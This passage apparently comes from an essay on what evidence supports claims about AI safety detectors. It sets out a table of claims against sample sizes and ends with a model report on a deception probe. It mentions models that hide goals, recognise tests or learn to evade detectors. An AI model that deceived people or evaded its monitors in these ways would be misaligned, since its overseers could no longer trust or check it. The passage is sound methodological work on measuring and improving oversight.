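| The detector caught every positive in this test set | Reliable labels, a record of the threshold and an exact count |
| It misses at most 5% of positives of this kind | A detector and threshold fixed in advance, and 59 independent positives of that kind with no misses |
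| It is a usable alarm for this kind | Also a low false-alarm rate per case reviewed; a 1% limit takes 299 independent harmless cases with no alarms |
| It seldom fails on new kinds of case | Tests on whole families that played no part in training; 59 families with no failures limit the share of failures to 5% |
| It misses few real attacks | Also planted cases or audits in real traffic, and skilled red teams that keep adapting |
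| It rarely misses strategic deception | Trustworthy positives from many independent models that nobody trained or told to deceive, and evidence that the models neither recognised the test nor learned to evade the detector |

A detector can meet one requirement and fail the next, as Google's linear probe did when the attack prompts became longer. The positive examples needed for the last claim don't yet exist.

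Developers could make their claims much clearer by publishing numbers they already have. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. An honest report on an imaginary deception probe might read:

> We fixed the probe and its threshold before the test. It missed none of 59 lies, each from a separate role-play scenario. If the scenarios were sampled independently, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for lies in scenarios of this kind is 5%. It raised false alarms on 4 of 1,000 ordinary conversations, so the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.9%. It missed more than 10% of the lies in six of the eight models that we had trained to hide a goal. Three outside reviewers put the chance that the role-play result holds for deception in deployment at 10%, 20%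 and 40%. We have no confirmed examples of strategic deception, so we make no claim about how often the probe would miss it. These figures no longer apply if we change the model, the layer or the threshold.

With a uniform prior, the result would guarantee even the most optimistic of those reviewers only 38% confidence that the probe misses at most 5% of deceptions in deployment.
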